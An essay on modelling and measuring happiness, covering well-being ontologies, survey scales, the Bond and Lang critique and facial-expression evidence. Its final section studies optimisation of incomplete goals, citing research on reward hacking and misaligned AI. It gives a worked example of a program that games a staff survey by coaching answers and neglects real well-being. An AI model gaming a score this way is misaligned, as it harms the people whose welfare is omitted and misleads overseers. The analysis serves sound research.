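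Beverley and Hurley want a foundation for ontologies of well-being that doesn't require anyone to decide whether well-being is pleasure, getting what one wants, or having certain objectively good things in one's life. They begin with comparisons between a person's actual life and how it would otherwise have gone. The other life belongs to a "counterpart", the same person in the most similar possible world where things went differently. Their four principles are:

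```
COUNT     value of an event for S at a time
             =  S's well-being then  −  well-being then of the counterpart

for whom the event didn't happen
AGGRO     S's welfare  =  some function of the values of events for S over time
WELFARE   value of S's life over a period
             =  S's welfare  −  the counterpart's welfare
BRIDGE    S's aggregate well-being is positively correlated with S's welfare
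```

COUNT works for simple misfortunes. Suppose Jack runs up a hill, falls and hits his head. If his well-being is 3 and would otherwise have been 7 (the numbers are illustrative), the fall has a value of −4 for him. COUNT works less well for Jill, who finds the run painful but will be healthier for it, because under COUNT the run is bad for her at the time. AGGRO and WELFARE therefore include the rest of her life, where the later benefits can outweigh the pain.

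Beverley and Hurley argue against having AGGRO simply add up the values. They imagine that Jack becomes a researcher on addiction. In one version of his life, he prepares by living with his parents, reading and working with recovering addicts. In another, he becomes addicted and recovers. His well-being over those years is lower in the second version, but given his goals, they think his welfare is arguably higher. BRIDGE is meant to allow for this by requiring only that well-being and welfare generally rise together.

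A program could infer very little from BRIDGE because it states only a correlation, which allows exceptions. If Jack's aggregate well-being is low, his welfare may or may not be low, and it doesn't follow that the addicted Jack is better off. Beverley and Hurley acknowledge that they leave the exact relationship open.

They also don't explain how to find the levels of well-being that COUNT subtracts. A ranking isn't enough, because if Ana can say only that Tuesday was better than Monday, nobody can calculate the difference. They mention questionnaires, including the Short Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Well-Being Scale, but don't argue that a score on one could serve as the level. Even a perfect questionnaire would supply only one of the two levels, because nobody can give it to a counterpart. Researchers could estimate the other level by comparing people who had some experience with similar people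 who didn't, but that usually gives an average for a group and not a value for Jack.

Even without numbers, a modeller can still use the principles to record what a claim of harm means and to distinguish harm at a time from harm over a life. But a database could not calculate the value of Jack's fall from these principles alone.

### Jessica and her group

Beverley and Hurley's hardest case is Jessica, who campaigns for women's rights long before the cause is popular. She spends much of her life frustrated and in pain, goes to jail for trying to hold a rally, and dies without seeing any success. Later activists win and remember her struggle as a milestone. The four principles imply that her well-being and welfare were low, which seems right, but many people would also say that the later victory adds value to her life.

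The main theories of well-being have different implications for this case. If well-being is a balance of pleasure and pain, the victory can't affect Jessica's, because she is dead. If it is getting what one wants, the victory raises her well-being after her death by fulfilling her wishes, which Beverley and Hurley find hard to accept. If it includes objective goods such as acting justly, her life went well after all. Only this last theory fits the case easily, but Beverley and Hurley were aiming for neutrality and would lose it by relying on that theory.

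Beverley and Hurley respond by attributing the added value to the group of activists. In BFO, a function is a disposition that something has because evolution or a designer made it that way, such as a heart's function of pumping blood. They argue that groups have functions too. A hiring committee exists to choose candidates, people judge it by how well it does so, and it can malfunction. Its function also differs from its side effects, much as pumping blood differs from the thumping noise a heart makes.

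The paper rejects defining a group's well-being by how its members feel, because promoting someone in severe pain to a leading position would then immediately make the group worse off. It also rejects defining well-being by what all the active members want. In its example, a man called James marches with a white supremacist group only because his friends do. If James doesn't care whether the group achieves its aims, then under that definition the group would gain nothing by achieving them.

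On this account, a group's well-being at a given time depends on the value of all the activities its members carry out in their roles. An activity has positive value to the extent that it realises the group's function, and even an unsuccessful attempt has some value. The group's well-being over a longer period depends on its well-being at each time within that period. Jessica's campaigning made a little progress, so it contributed to the flourishing of a movement that outlived her, although her own well-being stayed low.

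This is consistent, but it doesn't quite answer the question that Jessica's case raised. People who think the victory made *her* life more valuable learn only that it was good for her movement. "Flourishing" here also means working well, whether or not the group is good, so James's group would flourish by achieving its aims. A group's flourishing may be much easier to measure than its members'. For example, one can count the children a literacy charity has taught to read without asking how its volunteers feel. An organisation that adopted the model should keep the two separate, or it could report that the charity is flourishing while its volunteers are miserable.

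A smaller problem would stop the model from running as written. Beverley and Hurley say that no role is a disposition, but then define a role as a disposition. A program that applied both statements would infer that nobody has a role. This looks like a slip, and a broader word in the definition would fix it. Beverley and Hurley describe building a more complete ontology as the next step.

### The rules that ontology builders use to exclude terms

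Ontology builders do reject terms, but measurability isn't one of their usual tests. One of those tests requires every concept to have precise features that distinguish it from its neighbours. Happiness does badly on this test in the Emotion Ontology, because its formal conditions are that it is an emotion process and has positive valence, and hope, pride and curiosity have the same conditions. A program therefore can't use the conditions to distinguish happiness from hope, though the ontology does classify joy and contentment as kinds of happiness. Anger and fear do better, because anger requires an appraisal of unjust treatment and fear an appraisal of danger. The lack of distinguishing conditions for happiness is a reason to write a better definition, as Hobbs and Gordon tried to do. It would be a reason to drop the term only if nobody could write one.

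Another test is whether a term is useful. Ontology builders write "competency questions", which the finished ontology should be able to answer. A payroll office might ask who holds post17 and what that person earns, and neither question requires a term for happiness. If the personnel department asks which teams were unhappy before people resigned, the ontology needs one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that builders can write an ontology merely to pass its own test, so the questions should come from the people who will use it.

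The most philosophical test requires a term to refer to something real. Barry Smith and Werner Ceusters, who have both worked on the Emotion Ontology, recommend that scientific ontologies represent types of things in reality, not just concepts in people's heads. In 2010 Gary Merrill criticised this approach in the journal *Applied Ontology*. He accepted that biologists had found the method attractive but rejected its philosophical basis. Smith and Ceusters replied in the same journal that year that he had attacked views about types that they didn't hold and had found no errors in their work.

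The outcome of this dispute probably makes little difference to whether ontologies can include happiness. If Merrill is right, ontology builders can judge the term by whether it is clear and useful. If Smith and Ceusters are right, the term must also refer to something real, but they evidently think that terms for emotions do. *The Emotion Ontology* (Hastings, Ceusters and colleagues, 2011), which they wrote with two colleagues, describes good ontologies as defining "types of entities in reality" and presents one for emotions that includes happiness.

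### Engineering reasons for leaving happiness out

The better reasons for excluding happiness from a particular ontology concern the people who will enter and read the data.

Annotators, the people who label records, may not mean the same thing by "happiness". The Happier Lives Institute's *What does happiness mean?* (2025) reports that about two thirds of people use the word for an emotional state, while in about a third of cases it means well-being. If two annotators each chose a meaning independently in those proportions, they would disagree about 44% of the time. Dictionaries don't fully solve this. According to DanNet, the Danish counterpart of the English word database WordNet, WordNet has one sense of "happiness" that is a state of well-being and another that is the emotions people experience in that state.

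Splitting the category would help, but experts also disagree about emotions themselves. *The Emotion Frame Ontology* (De Giorgis and Gangemi, 2024) states that there is still no consensus on what emotions are or how to model them, so it represents several theories as separate, linked modules. MPAI, a standards organisation, lets others submit their own sets of emotions, each with the submitter's name and a version number. Both approaches let a reader find out which meaning an annotator was using, though neither makes people agree.

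The meanings of terms also drift. If a firm filled its Happiness field from interviews in 2022 and from a job satisfaction survey in 2025, a chart of the results would show a trend even if nobody's feelings had changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives preventing such drift as one of the main motives for building ontologies, so drift is a reason to add a careful definition rather than a bare label. People tend to overestimate how clear their own labels are. The encyclopedia compares them to someone who taps out the rhythm of a song and doesn't realise how hard it is for a listener to recognise the tune.

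Leaving the term out may not prevent its meaning from drifting either, because managers who want to record morale will probably type it into a notes field, where nobody checks what they mean by it.

The third worry is false precision. *Class Emotion*, by a developer called sansari, documents a program that stores the current intensity of an emotion as a whole number from 0 to 100. This is harmless for a simulated character, whose emotion is whatever the program makes it. But if a firm stored Ana's happiness as 63 and Ben's as 64, a reader might think Ben was happier, although there may be no basis for the difference. A modeller can avoid this by storing a few broad levels or a range, without deleting the category.

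These reasons are strongest when the people using the data don't have time to read definitions and no decision depends on how anyone feels. A firm in that position does itself no harm by leaving happiness out.

### Errors of omission and commission

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of error in an ontology. An ontology makes an error of commission if it requires something false, such as that the Earth is flat, and an error of omission if it lacks a concept its users need. An ontology that left everything out would make no errors of commission, but it would be useless.

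Declaring happiness and sadness contrary would be an error of commission, because people often have mixed feelings. Deleting that axiom would correct the error while keeping both words.

The Emotion Ontology has rules that give its anxious and irritable moods negative valence, but no such rule for its gloomy mood. A program that searches for unpleasant moods will therefore find anxiety and irritability but miss gloom. Someone probably forgot to add the rule, and nobody would take its absence as evidence that gloom is pleasant.

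Adding terms as a precaution often does little harm. The encyclopedia compares ontologies to software libraries, which may contain tens of thousands of functions that a given program never uses, with no harm to the program. The comparison fails for closed-world systems, which take an empty happiness field to mean that nobody is happy.

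## How far happiness can be measured

A firm that stores Ana's happiness as 63 and Ben's as 64 may have no basis for the difference, but that doesn't make every number about happiness baseless. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reports that close to 90% of its members ask nationally representative samples of people how satisfied they are with their lives. Many economists distrust the answers. Whether that distrust is justified depends on what someone wants to conclude from the answers.

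### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Statisticians sort scales by how far one could change the numbers without losing any information.

| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | Example | What it would let someone say about Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any relabelling that keeps the order | Finishing positions in a race | She was happier on Tuesday than on Monday |
| Interval | Adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive number | Temperature in Celsius | Her mood rose more between Monday and Tuesday than between Tuesday and Wednesday |
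| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Length in metres | She was twice as happy on Tuesday as on Monday |

A day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because the same two days are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. Ratios are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero and equal steps. Some scales for feelings arguably have a true zero (on the usual pain scale, 0 means no pain), but a pain of 8 is twice a pain of 4 only if the steps are also equal.

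Comparing the averages of two groups normally requires an interval scale. It also requires the people in both groups to use the numbers in the same way, and Robbins's doubt about comparing people applies to this second requirement. Economists often classify answers as either ordinal or "cardinal", where cardinal means at least an interval scale. *A Happy Probability* argues that this either/or choice is too narrow, and that researchers should ask how close the answers come to being cardinal.

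### Asking people how they feel

The simplest way to measure happiness is to ask people a single question about life satisfaction, such as "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", answered on a scale from 0 to 10.

Other methods are meant to measure feelings. In experience sampling, a phone prompts people several times a day, often at random moments, to record how they feel at that moment. The answers depend little on memory, which can distort them, but the method is expensive and interrupts people. The day reconstruction method, which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues introduced in 2004, is less intrusive. People divide the previous day into episodes, such as commuting or lunch, and rate how they felt during each one. Researchers can weight the ratings by how long each episode lasted.

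A method is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result again when nothing has changed. Alan Krueger and David Schkade tested this in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures* (2008) by interviewing 229 women twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between the two life-satisfaction answers was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The women also reconstructed a day and rated their feelings during it, and the correlation for positive minus negative feelings was 0.64. Some women's lives presumably changed in those two weeks, so these figures may understate how reliable the methods are.

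A reliability of about 0.6 is poor for judging individuals but quite good for judging large groups. Suppose life-satisfaction scores typically vary by about 2 points around their average (a standard deviation of 2). With a reliability of 0.59, the error in a single answer is typically about 1.3 points, so a one-point gap between Ana and Ben could easily be noise. The average of a random sample of 2,000 people would typically be off by less than 0.05 points.

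### Official practice

The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) recommends that national statistical offices treat that sample of 2,000 as a minimum and preferably use 5,000 or more. It divides subjective well-being into three parts: people's evaluations of their lives, their feelings, and their sense that what they do is worthwhile. For most questions it recommends a scale from 0 to 10 with words only at the two ends, partly because plain numbers encourage people to treat the steps as equal. It also recommends separate questions for good and bad feelings, since people can feel both strongly on the same day.

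Anyone who stores survey answers about happiness should also record how and when someone asked the question, because answers are higher on average by phone than in person, and a preceding question about income or unemployment can shift them. The OECD also rejects answers that one person gives on another's behalf. By that rule, a manager who enters "Ana is happy" has recorded an opinion about Ana rather than a measurement.

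The OECD (2025) cut its short list of core questions from five to three. The list now covers life satisfaction, whether the things people do are worthwhile, and pain over the past week. It no longer covers how happy, worried and depressed people felt the day before. The OECD still considers those questions valid, but dropped them to limit the survey's cost and length. They need large samples because one day may be untypical, and no single question can represent all feelings. The OECD chose pain instead because a question about it works well on its own.

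### Bond and Lang's objection

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang accept that people answer these questions sincerely, but deny that we can tell from the answers which of two groups is happier on average. In the simplest version of the problem, there are only three possible answers. Everyone in group A answers 2, while in group B, 60% answer 1 and 40% answer 3.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average | Average if the top answer stands for 5 |
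|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Group B | 60% | 0% | 40% | 1.8 | 2.6 |

If the answers are only ordinal, the labels 1, 2 and 5 represent them just as well as 1, 2 and 3 do, because both sets keep the same order. So the data don't determine which group is happier on average. A's lead disappears if the step from 2 to 3 is more than one and a half times the step from 1 to 2.

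The ranking can flip because B has more people at both the bottom and the top. If B had at least as large a share as A above every dividing line, and a larger share above at least one, B would rank higher under any labels that kept the order. Relabelling also doesn't change the ranking by median, because the middle person in A still gives answer 2 and the middle person in B still gives answer 1. But the median ignores how happy B's top 40% are, and the OECD recommends the mean because, with only eleven possible answers, the median often stays the same when people's answers change.

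Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, go further than relabelling. They point out that "very happy" covers a range of feelings, not a single level, so the people who choose it may differ a great deal. An example in Bond and Lang (2016), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, an earlier draft, shows why this matters:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
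| Group A | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Group B | 19% | 53% | 28% |

B has fewer people at the bottom and more at the top, so no relabelling of the three answers can put A ahead. Bond and Lang then assume, as researchers commonly do, that happiness in each group follows a bell curve (a normal distribution). They set the line between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" at 0 and the line between "pretty happy" and "very happy" at 1, and find the curves that fit the percentages. B has the higher mean, 0.60 against 0.50, but its happiness is also more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.68 against 0.59.

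Because B's curve is wider, the two curves imply that B has more people in extreme misery, hidden within the "not too happy" answer. Stretching the bottom of the scale makes that misery count for more:

```
h      = happiness on the bell-curve scale, with mean m and standard deviation s
new h  = −exp(−c × h)                      (keeps the order, for any c above 0)
mean of new h = −exp(−c × m + c² × s² / 2)
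```

The mean of the new scale falls as s rises, which counts against B. With these figures, A overtakes B once c is above about 1.75. The stretched distributions are then a little less lopsided than American incomes, and their long tail is on the unhappy side. Bond and Lang prove that whenever two such curves differ in spread, some transformation of this general kind reverses the ranking. Since two groups almost never have exactly the same spread, ranking their averages requires a further assumption.

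Bond and Lang then tested nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. Their empirical appendix, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2018), reports that none of the nine holds without an assumption about how happiness is distributed. Country rankings can also depend heavily on this assumption. Nigeria ranked first of 59 countries when they skewed happiness to the right, so that a few people were extremely happy, and last when they skewed it equally far to the left. Both distributions were about as skewed as wealth in the United States. Some rankings were more stable, with Mexico and Uzbekistan staying in the top ten under all four skewed distributions they tried.

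None of this is evidence that happiness doesn't exist. Bond and Lang assume that it does, and that each person's states of happiness have a definite order. They add that their argument would hold even if surveys measured happiness perfectly, as long as happiness itself is ordinal. They say the argument applies equally to pain ratings and restaurant hygiene grades. But they reject using average happiness to guide policy. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that Lang would prefer indicators such as suicide, longevity and illness. Those are easier to count, but a country could do well on all three while most of its people were bored and lonely.

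### Do the numbers predict what people do?

Nobody can check Ana's inner state directly, but one reply is that if her numbers meant nothing, they shouldn't predict what she does next. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used surveys that followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for decades, with about 700,000 observations. It compared people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year with whether they moved house, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital the next.

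Kaiser and Oswald compared a single satisfaction score with a set of economic and social facts, including income, employment, education, marital status and number of children. In 9 of the 12 combinations of country and action, the score predicted the action better than all of those facts together, though often by a narrow margin. For moving house in Germany, the model using the score explained 9.1% of the variation, and the model using the economic and social facts explained 8.9%. The score's largest lead was for British job changes, at 4.4% against 2.0%. The economic and social facts predicted better for moving house in Australia and for hospital visits in Britain and Australia, even though Kaiser and Oswald had no objective health data to include.

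This is good evidence that the scores carry information about something in people's lives. It is weaker evidence about happiness in general, because job satisfaction is a narrow attitude, and an employee who already plans to leave might give a low score for that reason.

Kaiser and Oswald also found that the chance of leaving fell by roughly equal amounts with each extra point of satisfaction, which they take as a sign that people space the numbers fairly evenly. That inference assumes that the chance of leaving is proportional to how people feel. If Ana's chance of quitting rose sharply only when she was miserable, and she also used the bottom of the scale unevenly, the two distortions could cancel and leave a straight line. This would be a surprising coincidence across several kinds of action in three countries, but the graphs alone can't rule it out. Bond and Lang make a related point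 about school tests, whose scores predict wages and employment but are still ordinal measures of what pupils know.

### How uneven are people's scales?

Bond and Lang showed that results can reverse, but not whether the distortions needed to reverse them are realistic. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied that reversals are impossible or implausible for almost all the variables researchers care about. To decide what counts as plausible, researchers have to find out how people space the numbers on the scale.

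Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States. After answering a life-satisfaction question from 0 to 10, each person moved sliders along a line so that the gaps matched how they had understood the numbers. The sliders started in random positions, so that the screen wouldn't suggest an answer. Kaiser and Lepinteur summarised each person's spacing as a single number:

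```
C = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (largest standard deviation possible)

C = 0   all the gaps are equal
C = 1   one gap takes up the whole scale, and all the others are zero
```

The average C was 0.17 in their preferred estimate. About 36% of people said they had meant the gaps to be exactly equal, and very few had a C above 0.5. As a check, they asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 10 and then state it, which gives the true distances between the ratings. The average C for height was about 0.14.

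In the example with groups A and B, making the top answer stand for 5 gives a C of 0.5, which means the answers are spaced more unevenly than almost anyone spaces them. But A's lead would disappear at a C of 0.2, which is close to the average person's. These comparisons assume that people space three answers about as evenly as eleven. So the dramatic reversal is unrealistic, but A's lead is still too small to trust.

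Kaiser and Lepinteur applied the same test to 28,522 estimates from 73 papers in leading economics journals. Each estimate describes how reported well-being differs with some factor, such as age or employment. About 60% of the estimates can change direction if any order-preserving relabelling is acceptable, but only about 25% can if C has to stay at or below about 0.2. Most of the estimates are for background factors, and the papers didn't print them. Almost none of the main results that were statistically significant (meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them) changed direction within that limit on C.

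Significance is more fragile. Plausible relabelling could remove the significance of about 85% of results that were only just significant, meaning those with a 1% to 5% probability of arising by chance if there were no real difference. Very strong results nearly always survived any relabelling. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025), had concluded more broadly that statistical inference becomes unreliable even when scales are only modestly uneven.

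Results from both sides of the debate suggest that trade-offs estimated from happiness data are unreliable. Using data on over 1.2 million Americans, Kaiser and Lepinteur estimated how much extra income would make up for the lower well-being that goes with unemployment. If the steps on the happiness scale are equal, someone on a typical income would need about $226,000 more a year. If the steps can be unequal, with a C of up to 0.2, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. Bond and Lang found that a one-point rise in unemployment lowered average life satisfaction in Europe 1.7 times as much as a one-point rise in inflation if satisfaction follows a bell curve. The ratio fell to 1.0 with a mild skew to the right and rose to 2.1 with an equally mild skew to the left.

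The evidence on spacing doesn't fully answer Bond and Lang, because it mostly concerns the distances between the eleven answers, whereas their proof relies on differences between people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Lepinteur reply that the results were nearly identical when they let people answer on a continuous line instead, so people who give the same answer seem to differ little when there are eleven to choose from. Surveys with three answers leave much more room for such differences.

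The slider task also assumes that people can sense the size of the gaps between their own levels of satisfaction. Someone who thinks that happiness can be ranked but not quantified will say that people were only spacing out numerals neatly. The test with heights shows that people can match numbers to real quantities fairly evenly, but nobody disputes that height is a quantity. More survey data may not settle this disagreement, because it is about the nature of happiness.

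The remaining problem is comparing different people's answers. Even if two people both space their numbers evenly, one person's 6 could feel like the other's 8. Bond and Lang tested whether different groups use the same standards wherever their data allowed it, and every time they rejected the hypothesis that they do, although the test depends on assumptions about the shape of the distribution of happiness. Comparisons between countries seem especially prone to this problem, because language and custom may affect what counts as a 6.

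The OECD discusses Bond and Lang's critique and concludes that researchers agree the data are meaningful for policy. That conclusion seems right for claims about direction, such as whether losing a job goes with lower satisfaction, but too strong for claims about exact amounts.

Measures of trust and willingness to take risks have the same difficulty. In the five most prestigious economics journals, 41% of the well-being estimates could change direction under some relabelling, compared with 56% for willingness to take risks and 58% for trust. A modeller who deletes Happiness because its scale may be uneven should therefore delete RiskTolerance and Trust as well.

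### Faces

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on reading happiness and other emotions from people's faces instead of asking them. They concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not reliably enough for anyone to infer an emotion from a face alone. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. Expressions also vary with culture and situation, and the same one can go with several emotions or with none. People also scowl when they concentrate and smile out of politeness.

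Smiles are an imperfect measure of happiness because people can be happy without smiling and can smile without being happy. Suppose Ana smiles in 60% of her happy moments and 40% of the rest. If an observer starts out 50% sure that she is happy, a smile should raise that only to 60%, and a straight face should lower it only to 40%. In this example, a program that recorded every smile as an instance of Happiness would be wrong 40% of the time. Using smiles as a training signal for an AI system would introduce the same error.

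These results count against using faces to identify anger, but not, by themselves, against the category Anger. To show that angry people often don't scowl, researchers need another way to tell who is angry, such as asking them or putting them in a situation that makes most people angry. Such a study relies on the category Anger, so it can hardly prove that there is no anger.

The evidence would count against happiness as a category if every other sign of it were just as unreliable. Barrett argues elsewhere that bodily responses and brain activity vary just as much, and that an emotion word covers varied states with no shared signature. If she is right, "happiness" may cover more than one kind of thing, as "jade" covers two different minerals. A modeller would then have reason to drop the Emotion Ontology's rule about happy facial expressions, but could still use "happiness" for what people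 report.

### Whether "happy" is purely psychological

Some experiments suggest that people use "happy" to mean more than a state of mind, which is what surveys and facial expressions are supposed to reveal. In *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)* (2011), Jonathan Phillips, Luke Misenheimer and Joshua Knobe asked people about a woman who feels good and is satisfied with her life. In one version she is a devoted mother, and in the other she is absorbed in chasing fame. People were less willing to call her happy when her life was shallow, although her state of mind was supposed to be the same. When the story gave her bad feelings instead, the value of her life made little difference to whether people called her unhappy.

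Phillips, Knobe and other colleagues followed this with five studies in *True Happiness* (2017). The effect also appeared among academics who study happiness, most of whom define it as purely psychological. To test whether readers simply doubted that a bad person could feel so good, the researchers also asked what the character was feeling. Differences in those answers didn't account for the effect.

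People may differ in what they mean by "happy". In a later series of studies, Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron found that for about two thirds of participants, judgements about whether someone was "happy" depended only on that person's state of mind. Judgements that used phrases such as "a good life" were more sensitive to outside circumstances. On this evidence, a purely psychological measure captures what most people mean by "happy" but misses something that a sizeable minority mean.

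The mismatch matters most when one person describes another. Ana probably doesn't assess her own virtue when she says she feels happy, but an annotator who reads about a cheerful fraudster may refuse to label him happy on moral grounds. A better questionnaire wouldn't solve this, because moral value isn't a feeling that the questionnaire missed. A modeller who wants to record only the feeling can name the category PleasantFeeling and tell annotators to ignore whether the person deserves it.

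### Which statements have good support

Whether happiness is "measurable" has no single answer, but particular statements about it can be sorted fairly well:

| Statement | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ana answered 7 on 4 March | Strong | It records an answer, and claims nothing about what lies behind it |
| People dissatisfied with their jobs are more likely to leave them within a year | Strong in Britain, Germany and Australia | The surveys recorded satisfaction first and departures afterwards |
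| Unemployed Americans rate their lives lower, on average, than similar people with jobs | Strong, if both groups use the scale alike | No relabelling of the eleven answers reverses it |
| Nigerians are happier, on average, than Swedes | Weak | The order depends on the assumed distribution |
| Unemployment lowers well-being as much as a particular loss of income does | Weak, except as a wide range | Slightly uneven steps change the amount a great deal |
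| Ana is happy, since she is smiling | Weak | People often smile for other reasons |
| Ben, at 64, is happier than Ana, at 63 | None | The gap is smaller than the likely error, and their standards may differ |
| Ben is twice as happy as Ana | None | None of these methods produces a ratio scale |

A formal model can reflect these differences. It can store each answer with its date, the wording of the question and the range of the scale. It can also let programs compare averages for large groups without letting them divide one person's score by another's.

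## What happens when only the measurable part is optimised

Leaving happiness out of a payroll database does little harm. At worst, a program that counts missing facts as false gives someone a wrong answer. The omission matters more once a firm gives a program a goal and lets it act, because a goal that omits happiness gives it a weight of zero, while a description that omits it leaves open how much it matters. Suppose a program's only goal is output, and it has to choose between two rotas, one of which produces slightly more but makes the whole staff miserable. The program will choose that rota, however large the difference in happiness, because it compares the two only by output.

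### Ten units to divide

Suppose a firm can divide ten units of resources between output and the well-being of its staff, and the true value of the result is:

```
value = √output + √well-being        (output + well-being ≤ 10)
```

Because of the square roots, each further unit of output or well-being adds less value than the last. The firm starts with an output of 1 and a well-being of 5, leaving four units idle, and tells a program to raise output.

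| Stage | Output | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 3.24 |
| Idle units used up | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Most of the well-being gone | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Output at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the program does what the firm would want, and it reaches the best possible division. From then on, it gains each unit of output by reducing well-being, and it continues because output is still rising. Most of the harm comes at the end, because the last unit of well-being is worth 0.84, while the four lost before it were worth 0.47 together. A firm that judged the program by its early results would therefore have trusted it before most of the harm occurred.

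Now suppose the firm includes well-being in the goal, but at half its proper weight. The program then maximises √output + ½√well-being, which gives an output of 8 and a well-being of 2. The true value is 4.24, about 95% of the best possible. Even a tenth of the proper weight gives 3.46. For any weight w, the result is:

```
true value = √10 × (1 + w) / √(1 + w²)
```

This is above 3.16 for every positive weight, even one that is much too large. In this example, an engineer who knows that well-being matters but has no idea how much should guess the weight. Deleting the term because she is unsure gives it a weight of zero, which is the worst one available.

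### Paying people for part of their job

Economists met this problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder. Critics thought they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't cover. (In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her pupils the answers.)

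Their simplest theorem is about a builder who is renovating a house. It makes these assumptions:

1. The builder divides his attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things like courtesy, care and good advice, which she can't.
2. Only the total amount of attention costs him anything, however he divides it.
3. Up to a point he is happy to work without a bonus.
4. If he gives no attention to the unmeasured part, the job is worth nothing to her, however punctual he is.
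5. His pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus or penalty proportional to measured performance.

The best contract therefore has no bonus. Any bonus, however small, makes an hour spent on punctuality more attractive to the builder than an hour spent on care, so he moves all his attention to punctuality and the job becomes worthless. Without a bonus, he doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he will follow the homeowner's instructions.

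This result is extreme because its assumptions are extreme. Few real tasks are perfectly interchangeable, and when one task makes another easier, a bonus for the first can help both. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude more generally that the case for rewarding one task gets weaker as competing tasks get harder to measure. So a firm that can't measure morale has a reason to reward output less strongly.

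That advice relies on the third assumption, that the builder works reasonably well without a bonus. A program that does nothing except maximise a score has no such habits to fall back on. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider an AI system that is somewhere in between. Its behaviour depends partly on the score and partly on what its designers really want:

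```
weight on a quality that the score covers = λ × score's weight + (1 − λ) × true weight
weight on a quality that the score omits  = (1 − λ) × true weight
```

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the system's behaviour that the score determines. Wang and Huang prove that such a system never gives an omitted quality more effort than the best division would, and usually gives it less. If λ is ½, the score covers only output, and all the other weights are 1, the system gives output a weight of 1 and well-being a weight of ½, as in the half-weight case above, which had 8 units of output and 2 of well-being.

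They conclude that reward hacking, which means raising a score without serving its purpose, is a structural result of limited evaluation and not a bug that engineers can correct. This seems right, but the theorem shows only that the result is worse than the best possible one. The firm's value of 4.24 is below the best possible 4.47 but still well above the 3.24 it started with.

### When an omission makes things worse than before

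Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when an incomplete goal does more harm than good. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, and a robot can change all of them. Raising any attribute uses up some of a limited capacity, and each attribute has a minimum. The robot maximises a goal that covers only some of the attributes.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's goal ends at its minimum. This is because, if one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed capacity to raise something in its goal, so the state would not be final.

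The second theorem adds the condition that, for any standard of how good the world should be, however low, the possible states meeting it form a bounded set. This means that pushing any attribute far enough, up or down, makes the world either impossible or worse than the standard. If the condition holds, pursuing any incomplete goal will eventually take the world below any given standard, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, this result does not hold for at least one incomplete goal.

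The condition typically holds when each further gain in an attribute brings less benefit for the resources it takes. It fails if people would always accept one thing in place of another. If true value in the worked example were output plus well-being, moving all ten units into output would leave true value at 10, so omitting well-being would do no harm.

The worked example fits the first theorem but not the second, because well-being stops falling at zero and the value at 3.16. For happiness, the possible damage depends largely on how low the minimum is. A system that can only remove people's enjoyment of their work does limited damage, whereas one that can drive them to exhaustion or despair may do far more. "Arbitrarily bad" is presumably an idealisation for any finite number of people, but the harm could still be severe.

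Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their results with a system that recommends posts or videos. Its designers value the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100, so the best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. The system would then end with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. The paper presents this as a case of the second theorem, but it seems to fit the first one better. Because the limit is on the squares, pushing well-being below zero would leave less room for revenue and engagement, so the loss can't grow without end.

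### When a crude term is worse than none

The half-weight term helped because the program could raise it only by raising well-being. Survey scores are different. Suppose the firm puts its staff survey into the goal at full weight, and the program can also spend resources on coaching people to give favourable answers. One unit of coaching raises the score as much as four units of real well-being:

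```
goal = √output + √(well-being + 4 × coaching)
output + well-being + coaching ≤ 10
```

The program now puts 2 units into output, 8 into coaching and none into well-being. The true value is 1.41, less than half what the firm would have got by leaving well-being out of the goal. At half weight, the program splits its resources equally between output and coaching, for a true value of 2.24. The term does less harm as its weight shrinks, and the best weight in this example is zero.

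The result depends on whether faking well-being through coaching raises the score more per unit than providing it does. If coaching raised the score less, the program would allocate nothing to coaching and reach the best division, 5 and 5. Before including a measure of happiness in a goal, a modeller should therefore ask how a clever employee who didn't care about happiness would raise the score.

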